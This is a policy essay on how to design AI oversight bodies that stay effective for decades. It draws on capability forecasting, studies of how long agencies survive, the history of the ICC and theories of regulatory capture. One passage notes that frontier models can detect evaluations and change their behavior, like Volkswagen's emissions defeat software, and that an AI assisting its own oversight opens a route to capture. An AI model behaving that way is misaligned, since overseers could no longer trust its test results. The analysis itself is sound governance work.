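# Designing AI oversight bodies that stay effective for decades

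## What AI oversight bodies do and why surprises threaten them

An AI oversight body is a public or publicly supervised organization that tests advanced AI models, sets rules for the companies that develop them, or enforces those rules. Britain set up the first in 2023, and the United States and the European Union had followed by mid-2024. These bodies focus mainly on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. They look for abilities that could cause large-scale damage, such as breaking into computer systems or designing biological weapons, and the governments behind them hope to learn of these abilities early enough to respond.

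A government that founds such a body has to write its law, hire its staff and set its budget based on a guess about what AI will be able to do, and when. Those guesses have been poor so far. The design problem is to build a body that keeps working after its founders' guess turns out to be wrong.

### Three kinds of body

A testing institute without legal powers can examine a model only if the developer agrees. It reports what it finds but cannot stop a release. A government can create such an institute quickly, because this requires no new law, and can redirect or close it just as quickly.

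The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November, CAISI still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

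Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department. In late 2026 it still had no statutory power over developers. It tests models before release by agreement and shares results with CAISI. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) presents this arrangement as a model for cooperation between allies.

A regulator with statutory powers can demand information, order changes and impose fines. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the power to fine those developers took effect on August 2, 2026, so by late 2026 the Office had held it for only a few months.

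The remaining kind is the self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under the supervision of a government agency. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. An SRO for AI was still a proposal in 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version on July 14, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe how it would work in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Developers would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. They also identify a difficulty with using an SRO for AI. An AI tester would almost immediately produce information that was itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination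 has ever done.

### Three surprises

A capability surprise is an AI ability that arrives earlier, later or in a different form than the oversight body's rules and plans assumed. An ability that every expert saw coming can still be a surprise if the law did not provide for it. Abilities the body had prepared for are not surprises, even if they astonish the public.

Reasoning models are one example. Until 2024, the usual way to make a more capable model was a larger training run, with more data, chips and money. Lawmakers therefore defined frontier models by the cost of training or by a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in a long written chain of steps before it answers. Developers train an existing model to do this by giving it problems with checkable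 answers and reinforcing the chains that end in a correct answer. Giving the model more computing time per question improves it further, and neither step requires a larger initial training run.

California's legislature had just passed a bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but Winter and Bullock note that the threshold would have been outdated within months anyway. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to the best of its day. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, though that figure excludes everything before and after the final run, so the real gap was narrower than it looks. R1 contradicted the assumption that the size or price of a training run shows how capable a model is. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI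 in the public sector*, concludes that rules tied to one such variable are likely to be incomplete. Capability gains were also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

In spring 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a new model called Claude Mythos Preview that had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical". A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. The failed assumption in this case was that a company would have to break the law before it could do something dangerous with a model, which would give the authorities a reason to step in. Winter and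 Bullock judge that releasing a model of this ability to the public without warning would probably have been lawful in the United States, so the public's protection depended on what Anthropic chose to do.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Both nonetheless moved up their own switch to those standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are.

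Two assumptions proved wrong. Organizations had planned the switch around the arrival of large quantum computers, which engineers are still trying to build, and had expected years of notice. Oversight bodies also time much of their work around a model's release, testing the model shortly before it and collecting incident reports after it. But these models affected internet security while they were still inside the companies, and the US government learned of the findings because the companies chose to report them.

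### How fast ability grows, and how well anyone can tell

An oversight body needs a way to measure AI capabilities to tell whether its plans are becoming outdated. The best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

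METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length *t*. An AI agent then tries each task six times. To the results METR fits a logistic curve, which in simplified form is

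P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works alone for two hours; on tasks it can do, it is usually several times faster than a person. Nor does it mean that the model can do any two-hour job. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR likens its human yardstick to a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project before.

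Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They put the best models of the time at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 35-fold at the first rate and about 1,000-fold at the second, which matters a great deal to anyone writing a rule meant to last.

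Equal multiples can be unequal steps in difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much unreliable estimates of human completion times affect the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variant of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An oversight body can therefore rely on the trend more safely than on any one model's horizon, so a rule that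 took effect at a horizon of exactly 40 hours, say, would depend on the less reliable measure.

METR also warns that measurement is getting harder, partly because the models have become too capable for its tests. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, illustrates the problem with one model whose time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

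Harder tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

Much of the work that matters also has no answer a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Yet newer models had improved on such tasks from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. Human judges have to score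 it, and a slow shift in their verdicts is much harder to plot than a pass rate.

Forecasts by Cotra, a researcher now at METR, show how this affects planning. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after the record had gone from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months, she called her forecasts much too conservative. By November the figure had risen to 27 hours. The task set had changed, so the comparison is loose, but the January guess may have been closer than it looked in March. An agency that had rewritten its plans because of the March number would have been reacting partly to noise.

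### Three trajectories

Nobody can say how fast AI will progress, so an oversight body's design has to work under several trajectories. Xavier advises public institutions to prepare for progress that slows, continues at about its current rate or speeds up substantially, and cites scenario work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, which finds too little evidence to rule any of these out. Three trajectories based on these possibilities are enough to test a design.

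In a sudden jump, an ability passes a level within months that the body's plans had placed years away. The cryptographic findings look like a jump in a single field, and they came while METR's broader measure was following a regular curve, so steady average progress does not protect the body from such jumps. When a jump happens, the time each response takes matters most. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model, while amending a statute takes many months and may fail for lack of votes.

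Under steady fast growth, AI ability doubles every few months at a roughly constant pace. No single release causes alarm, and the rules gradually go out of date. Institutions have a bad record with this kind of change. Winter and Bullock recall that the International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 percent a year.

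A plateau is a period of several years in which frontier ability stops rising, or rises too slowly to matter for policy. METR has seen no sign of one, but it explains that the data could not give much warning, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth and tiny differences in the measurements lead to wildly different estimates of where the curve will flatten. Winter and Bullock concede that if progress stalled short of transformative systems, most of the preparation they recommend would be redundant. Some oversight would still be needed, because the models that can already find thousands of software flaws would still exist.

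Over decades, a body will almost certainly face more than one of these. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for ten years, it would grow from 27 hours to more than 100 million working years, which is longer than any real task. Well before then, either the trend must slow or the measure must stop being meaningful.

### Four ways to fail

First, a surprise can leave the body's rules covering the wrong things. SB 1047's cost threshold would have missed DeepSeek's model, and a duty that begins at release would not have applied to the models behind the cryptographic findings. The EU's AI Act attaches its duties to models instead of to the companies that make them, and Winter and Bullock report that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

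An oversight body can also have the right rules but fail to understand what it sees. An inspector with full access to those unreleased models would still have needed expert cryptographers to recognize what they had found. Nguyen and colleagues write that the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and observe that this expertise is increasingly concentrated inside the companies.

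An oversight body may also understand the danger but lack the authority to act. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies currently grant testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A testing institute that finds something alarming can only warn someone with more power, who may have to improvise, as the US government did in June 2026 when it restricted the most advanced models with export controls. The authority to act should exist before the danger appears, because recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers takes years.

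Finally, a body may make decisions that nobody accepts. Developers can stall, courts can overturn its orders, and the next government can disown it. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. CAISI's troubles illustrate the same risk. Outsiders cannot assess the work of an institute that no longer publishes, and when its staff report to the White House, people will suspect that politics shapes the findings, whether or not it does.

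Fixing one failure can cause another. An agency that may redefine "frontier model" whenever it likes will keep its coverage up to date. Winter and Bullock favor giving an agency this power, but they acknowledge that people generally regard agencies as less accountable than legislatures, and that wide discretion over so important a technology can raise constitutional problems. They think supervision by Congress and the White House can partly address these concerns, but the CAISI reports give reason to doubt that White House supervision helps with acceptance.

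### What "effective for decades" would look like

Survival is a weak test of an oversight body because an agency can outlive its usefulness by half a century. Nguyen and colleagues offer a better test, which is whether regulators and the public trust the institution for decades or somebody has to rebuild it after its first crisis of confidence. Trust is hard to observe directly, but records exist for much of what should earn it.

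Each year, an outsider could use independent tests to list the most capable models and count how many fall under the body's rules. For each serious new ability, the outsider could compare when the body learned of it with when the developer did, then count the days until the first binding step. That count is useful mainly when compared with the time other developers took to reach the same ability. A testing institute doesn't issue orders, so the outsider would instead check whether anyone with power acted on its findings.

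An oversight body's record can also show acceptance, such as when developers follow its orders without suing, governments of different parties renew its budget, and foreign authorities rely on its results instead of repeating the tests. The record should also show restraint, including restrictions the body lifted once the evidence went against them, because a body could score well on speed and coverage by restricting everything.

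To count as effective for decades, a body would have to keep up such a record under several governments and through at least one jump, a long stretch of steady growth and a plateau. The oldest AI oversight body dates from 2023, so any evidence about what lasts for decades has to come from agencies in other fields.

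## What older technical agencies can and cannot teach

Political scientists have tracked the creation and abolition of American federal agencies since the 1970s. Their samples range from a few dozen agencies to several hundred, enough for a rough estimate of a new oversight body's chances of survival. But the data show only whether an agency existed, and an agency can last a century while doing its job badly.

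### How long agencies live

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman published the first of these counts in 1976 as *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* Of the 175 organizations he listed inside the executive departments as of 1923, only 27, or 15 percent, had disappeared by 1973. He concluded that agencies are very durable, though not immortal.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, argued that Kaufman's method biased the sample toward durable agencies. Kaufman looked at only two years, so the study missed any agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950, as well as any that failed before 1923. It also left out independent regulatory commissions, which may be less secure than agencies inside a department. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, quote Kaufman's admission that the selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity".

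Lewis used the federal government's official directory to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. The article gives this share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the work.

When one of these agencies ended, another usually took over its work. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. By that rule, the US AI Safety Institute survived its conversion into CAISI because it stayed inside NIST. Lewis also left out research institutions and small offices, so the count might not have included the institute.

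To find out what puts agencies at risk, Lewis estimated a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends at a given age if it has lasted that long. In a simplified yearly form,

h(*t*) = (agencies that end at age *t*) / (agencies that reach age *t*)

Lewis then used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each circumstance multiplies this rate. The rate was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president at the agency's founding. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency, because an agency's defenders are more likely to control one branch under divided government. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. A testing institute that a government sets up without a law is therefore more vulnerable.

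An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die, which would make the first years the most dangerous. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) proposed instead that the risk starts low, rises as bad news accumulates, and falls again once the worst agencies have gone. In this account, politicians cannot see directly whether a new agency is competent and loyal, so they learn mainly from its failures. Because failures are rare, and closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, they wait for more evidence.

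The risk of closure followed this pattern in data on 395 agencies, 227 of which had ended. The risk peaks between the fifth and twelfth years in two models that assume a smooth curve, and between the second and fifth in a model that estimates each year separately. The pattern held after Carpenter and Lewis allowed for changes of party, so it does not arise only because an agency's founders lose office. The British institute will turn five in 2028, and its American and European counterparts will have reached that age by mid-2029. The estimates come only from American agencies, but politicians elsewhere also learn slowly and find closures expensive.

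Features that protect an older agency can endanger a new one. Boin and colleagues traced the 63 federal organizations created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. More than half were gone within twelve years, before a Republican president or Congress could close them. Formal independence raised the risk of termination at first and lowered it only after about five and a half years. Having a board or commission instead of a single head followed the same pattern, with the turning point at about six and a half years. These turning points are rough because the sample is small and comes entirely from the Depression.

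Adapting to new conditions may not always help an agency survive. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) followed 142 independent federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, 74 of which ended, and counted every change in their official mission statements. Agencies that changed their missions before the legislature had acted were more likely to end. Staying the same gave no clear advantage, and changing in response to new legislation seemed safest. Some of this may be reverse causation, because an agency in trouble has more reason to rewrite its mission. But some cases fit the finding, such as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which was closed in 1995. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many of the Republicans who closed it resented its expansion beyond its original charter. An AI oversight body may have to take up a new danger before any law mentions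 it, which is the kind of change that carried the higher risk.

### Why a surviving agency may stop working

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the classic account of how regulatory commissions decline in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He argued that they pass through four stages. During gestation, public anger over some abuse grows until the legislature acts. In its youth, the commission is eager but inexperienced, and it faces an industry with better lawyers and more at stake. By maturity, the public has lost interest, and the commission relies on the firms it regulates for information and goodwill. In old age, it mainly protects the existing firms, until a scandal or crisis forces a change.

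George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted that most regulators had served the public even in their early years. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something that industries demand, because a government can protect existing firms by keeping out new competitors, fixing prices and holding back substitutes. A few firms with much at stake can organize to obtain these favors, while millions of customers who each lose a little cannot. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railroads had longer hauls and so faced less of a threat from trucks. When such pressures prevail, a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public, which is called regulatory capture.

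Daniel Carpenter, Lewis's co-author on agency lifetimes, replied that some agencies act on their own judgment for long periods and that reputation makes this possible. *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter's history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes this case most fully. When doctors, scientists and journalists believe that an agency can do something nobody else can, politicians and companies suffer if they overrule it. The FDA gained much of this standing in 1962, when the public learned that its reviewer Frances Kelsey had held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. Carpenter also warned in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that a pattern of decisions favorable to established firms does not prove that those firms have captured the regulator, because a cautious regulator that is still learning about products and their makers can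 produce the same pattern.

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first independent federal regulatory agency, is a good case for testing all three. It lasted from 1887 to 1995. The Federal Lawyer (2015) recounts that Congress created it after public outrage at the rates railroads charged for cargo.

*The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952) explains the rise and decline of the Interstate Commerce Commission by who supported it. Farmers and commercial shippers pushed for the law that created it, and for two decades the railroads and the courts hampered it. In 1906 Congress gave the commission the power to set maximum rates, and the next ten years were its best. After the First World War its old allies gradually stopped supporting it, partly because it had ended the worst abuses and partly because farmers had lost political weight. The commission turned for support to the railroads,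 which had come to accept it. Richard Olney, a lawyer, had predicted in the 1890s that the commission would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

By 1952 railroad associations were warmly praising the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) while trucks and aircraft took business from the railroads. Congress had put trucking under the ICC in 1935, but Huntington judged that it remained primarily a railroad agency. The Supreme Court upheld the commission in about 93 percent of its cases from 1936 to 1940, but in 74 percent from 1946 to 1950. Huntington thought the commission might soon disappear or sink to second rank. Congress removed much of its power over railroads and trucks in 1980 but did not abolish it until 1995, when a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining work.

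Bernstein's stages fit the middle of the ICC's history well, but this is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because Bernstein based the theory partly on the ICC. The stages fit the early and late periods badly. The commission was strongest when it was between about twenty and thirty years old, and in the late 1970s, when the theory would place it in old age, its leaders began opening trucking to competition before Congress told them to.

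Stigler's theory fits the decades when the commission relied on railroad support. Its account of the commission's founding is open to dispute. In Huntington's account the railroads opposed regulation, while the historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that many railroad managers had wanted it to end their rate wars. The 1980 reform is harder to explain with Stigler's theory, because the trucking companies and their union fought to keep regulation and lost.

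Reputation helps explain why the ICC lasted so long. Even in a critical article, Huntington credited it with an enviable reputation for honesty, impartiality and expertise. But the ICC earned that reputation through its work with railroads, and the reputation did little to make it a good regulator of trucks. Carpenter's theory needs qualifying, because the effect of a reputation depends on who admires the agency and for what.

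An AI oversight body could follow the same path without any corruption. The ICC relied on the railroads partly because it needed their cooperation as its job expanded, and AI testers now depend on developers for access to models. A body that built its skills and relationships around one way of making AI would be poorly placed to oversee AI if another method replaced it.

### Choosing which agencies to study

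Researchers looking for lessons about AI have mostly picked their historical cases by intuition, as Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, point out. Their own study, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, searched systematically across US federal agencies. They scored each agency on five measures:

- the number of restrictive terms in its regulations
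- the share of its staff with a doctorate
- its large fines against companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American firms
- how often its regulations use terms for assessing risk
- how often they use terms for assessing uncertainty

They also tried to measure attention to unlikely catastrophes, which is close to what worries people about frontier models, but dropped the measure because it gave no valid results.

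The Environmental Protection Agency came first, scoring nearly twice as high as the second-place Federal Reserve. The top 5 percent also included several financial regulators, the office that licenses commercial space launches, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some of the counting is crude. The FDA scored zero for assessing uncertainty, although its drug reviewers weigh uncertain evidence all the time. The list also counts only fines from 2000 onward, so an agency that closed earlier, as the ICC did, cannot score on that measure. A high score means that an agency resembles an AI regulator in some respects, not that it works well. Anderson-Samways and colleagues offer the list as a source of case studies and do not endorse the agencies on it.

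Famous agencies that survived are the easiest to study, but studying only them can mislead. Boin and colleagues found that independence and a board made young agencies more likely to die. Someone who looked only at surviving New Deal agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, would miss this, see that both features had served those agencies well, and might recommend them to every new agency. A trait common among long-lived agencies may have been just as common among those that failed, so learning whether it helped requires studying both groups. Closed agencies such as the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated airline fares and routes, therefore deserve as much attention as the FDA.

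### Where the comparison fails

Lessons about politics carry over to AI fairly well, because governments change and friendly interest groups lose influence whatever an agency regulates. Lessons about rules, tests and expertise depend more on the technology, and AI differs from railroads, drugs and aircraft in seven ways that matter here.

The most obvious difference between AI and the industries that older agencies regulated is speed. Trucks took decades to become a serious rival to the railroads, and the Interstate Commerce Commission still adjusted too slowly. At METR's latest doubling time, AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people) would grow about a hundredfold in the two years that a new statute might take. This weakens the lesson that an agency should let the legislature move first. Waiting may still be the safest way for an agency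 to survive, but its rules could be badly out of date by the time the legislature acts.

AI also has almost unlimited uses. A single frontier model can write software, tutor a child and help plan a cyberattack, and nobody can list its uses in advance the way regulators list a drug's approved uses before it goes to market. Older agencies built their reputations by knowing one industry thoroughly. An AI oversight body would struggle to do the same because AI affects every industry.

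Early commissions were supposed to build expertise through long experience, but Bernstein complained in *The Regulatory Process* in 1961 that nobody had tested whether they did. The prospects look worse for AI, because much of the relevant skill is held by a few developers and keeps changing. An agency that counts on learning its industry over ten or twenty years may never catch up. Bernstein also observed that when a technology is unstable and largely untested, regulating an industry can become indistinguishable from promoting it. That makes the standard advice to separate the two harder to follow.

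Older safety regulators could usually rely on a settled science of measurement. American rules require the structure of a large airliner to hold one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds, and engineers agree on how to check this. In AI, by contrast, METR's time horizon estimates have wide margins of error for any one model. Aircraft-style licensing needs test results that mean the same thing to everyone, and AI testing cannot yet provide them for most of the abilities that matter.

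Agencies also tend to approve products on the assumption that they won't change after inspection. The FDA has begun to relax this assumption for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates, and the agency reviews it together with the device. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes most of these devices as narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess.

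Frontier models pose a harder problem because recent ones can detect an evaluation and adjust their behavior. Rost argues that full access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, does not solve this. Older regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers uncovered this by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so investigators could look for the code, but an AI model can learn such behavior in training without anyone writing it. A good test result before release is therefore weaker assurance for a model than for a car, and observation after release matters more.

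Regulators of physical goods can rely on the goods being hard to copy. The FDA can order a recall, and nuclear inspectors can count and seal uranium stocks. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, anyone abroad can copy the file, and no recall will reach every copy. A national ban on a model therefore protects less than a national ban on a drug would, and a decision made after publication may have little effect.

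An AI model can help regulate AI by reading incident reports, writing test questions and checking another model's code, whereas locomotives could not help the ICC set freight rates. An oversight body might therefore do much more with a small staff than any older agency could, so older agencies' staffing levels are a poor guide to what it needs. These tools also create a route to capture that Bernstein and Stigler did not have to consider, because the company under inspection may also supply the inspector's software. Rost argues that disclosure stops being an adequate remedy once an AI system takes part in its own oversight. Rost offers this as a hypothesis because it rests on six cases that Rost alone rated, and those cases cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions.

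### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, believe that people exaggerate differences like these. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in control. They argue that new methods can appear quickly in a laboratory, but companies need longer to turn them into useful products, and organizations need longer still to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous.

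On this view, a regulator should watch how fast people adopt AI more closely than how fast the models improve, and agencies that already oversee medicine or transport will have time to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They are wary of policies that try to keep powerful models in few hands.

Some of the evidence available in 2026 suggests that the newest kind of AI may be adopted slowly. Rost reports that the FDA, an established agency, had authorized more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025. These were narrow systems, and none used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Progress on the models was also uneven, and the speed-up that Epoch AI measured came mainly in work a computer can check. Much professional work can't be checked this way, so adoption may lag well behind the headline measures.

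The discoveries in computer security are evidence against them. Models found the software flaws and the cryptographic weaknesses before those models were in wide use. An attacker with such a model would not have to wait for any industry to reorganize. Slow adoption can even increase the danger, because defenders have to change their systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew of the cryptographic weaknesses before almost anyone else, could not switch to new encryption immediately.

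Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that automated flaw-finding tends to favor defenders, who can search their own software before attackers do. The developers did search first in these cases, but a less careful company with the same ability could have behaved differently.

The argument from slow adoption is convincing for AI in hospitals, courts and banks, where most harm comes through use and existing agencies can correct their rules as they see results. It is much weaker for AI capabilities that let a few people attack systems everyone shares. Older agencies and their legislators learned a great deal from accidents, but the first accident involving these capabilities could do too much damage for regulators to rely on learning that way.

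## Writing a mandate that keeps its reach as the technology changes

An oversight body's mandate defines in law its duties, whom it oversees and which powers it may use. The founders of an AI oversight body cannot count on learning from a first accident, so they have to choose its initial powers while they still know little about the technology.

### What to grant at the outset

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a strategy they call radical optionality. Governments would hold off on substantive rules, such as a safety test that every model must pass before release, and build the ability to write good rules quickly. The argument assumes that AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses will bring it under some government oversight, and that building the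 capacity for that oversight takes years.

Most of the early powers would concern information. Developers would report test results and security measures to the government, publish their safety policies and, later, admit auditors. Employees could report a serious danger without fear of retaliation, even if their employer had broken no law. The government would recruit more experts than it currently needs, and agencies could update definitions without a new statute.

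Winter and Bullock argue that almost nothing in their strategy would slow developers down. They estimate that a reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The strategy is radical mainly because they would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against a company it disliked.

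Some people want a licensing law now, which would forbid developers to release a model, or in stricter versions to build it, until they had shown that it was safe. Supporters argue that when the worst outcome is an irreversible catastrophe, even a small chance of it outweighs large benefits. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, points out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is hard to ignore because companies cannot sell a drug until the agency approves it. Fines alone, by contrast, have become a minor business expense for the largest AI firms.

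Winter and Bullock reply that research would continue in authoritarian states, that advanced AI might itself prevent a war or a pandemic, and that governments are bad at predicting technology. They illustrate the last point with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. That point matters most for a mandate. Licensing requires a standard for applicants to meet, and AI testing cannot yet supply one for most dangerous abilities.

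Others would leave the companies alone. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, favors "permissionless innovation", under which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Supporters point to nuclear power, where heavy regulation arguably kept plants too expensive to compete and left people breathing more polluted air. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, told the interviewer Wiblin that early rules could lock society into solving the wrong problem with the wrong tools.

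Winter and Bullock accept much of this for ordinary technologies, but they answer that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and that an unprepared government is likely to write harsher and clumsier rules once it is frightened. The export controls of June 2026 partly support their argument. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that the controls forced Anthropic to disable a newly released model, that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and that officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

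A harder objection is that a body with capacity but no powers may get those powers too late. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. Those five include continued gains in training efficiency and the release of a dangerous model's weights. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, which fill data centers that a government can find, but running the finished model takes only a few. Once it exists, a government has to worry about small clusters of chips everywhere, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett adds that no clear signal marks the point of no return, so a government that waits for proof of danger may find its powers useless.

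Winter and Bullock wrote four months earlier and do not list this among the objections they answer. Their closest response is that preparation must start now because it will probably be too late for proportionate action once the risks are unmistakable. They also advise supporters of stricter laws to back these measures in the meantime, since a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of passing soon. Bullock (2026) concedes that someone convinced of the need for strict rules will think the strategy does not go far enough, but argues that it would still improve on the status quo.

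That reply shows that radical optionality is better than nothing, which doesn't fully answer Barnett's objection. A government could collect excellent reports for five years while the chips it would later need to monitor spread around the world. The two sides are closer on immediate policy than on principle, though. Barnett also asks for mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection, and none of the early measures in *The Closing Window* would halt development. They differ mainly on hardware, where Barnett would require new chips to report their location and would limit direct sales to small buyers. Both measures impose costs on business.

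Founders can settle much of this dispute by asking which powers they could add later without lasting harm. A legislature can add a licensing standard once better tests exist, but it would struggle to reconstruct a register of chips after years of untracked sales. The case for granting powers early is therefore strongest for powers that cover large chip stocks and unreleased models, and for the power to update definitions. The first statute should also include a narrow power to hold back a particular model after stated findings, because without it an emergency would lead to the kind of improvisation seen in 2026.

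### How a legal definition goes out of date

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have failed to keep its reach despite having an updating mechanism. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" had to be trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From January 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models, but the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the cost test to reassure startups that the bill would not affect them.

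DeepSeek's reported training cost of $6 million was about one-seventeenth of SB 1047's $100 million cut-off. Costs excluded from that figure would probably not have counted, because the law counted only the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The agency could not have brought the model under the law by lowering the compute threshold, because a covered model also had to exceed the cost cut-off.

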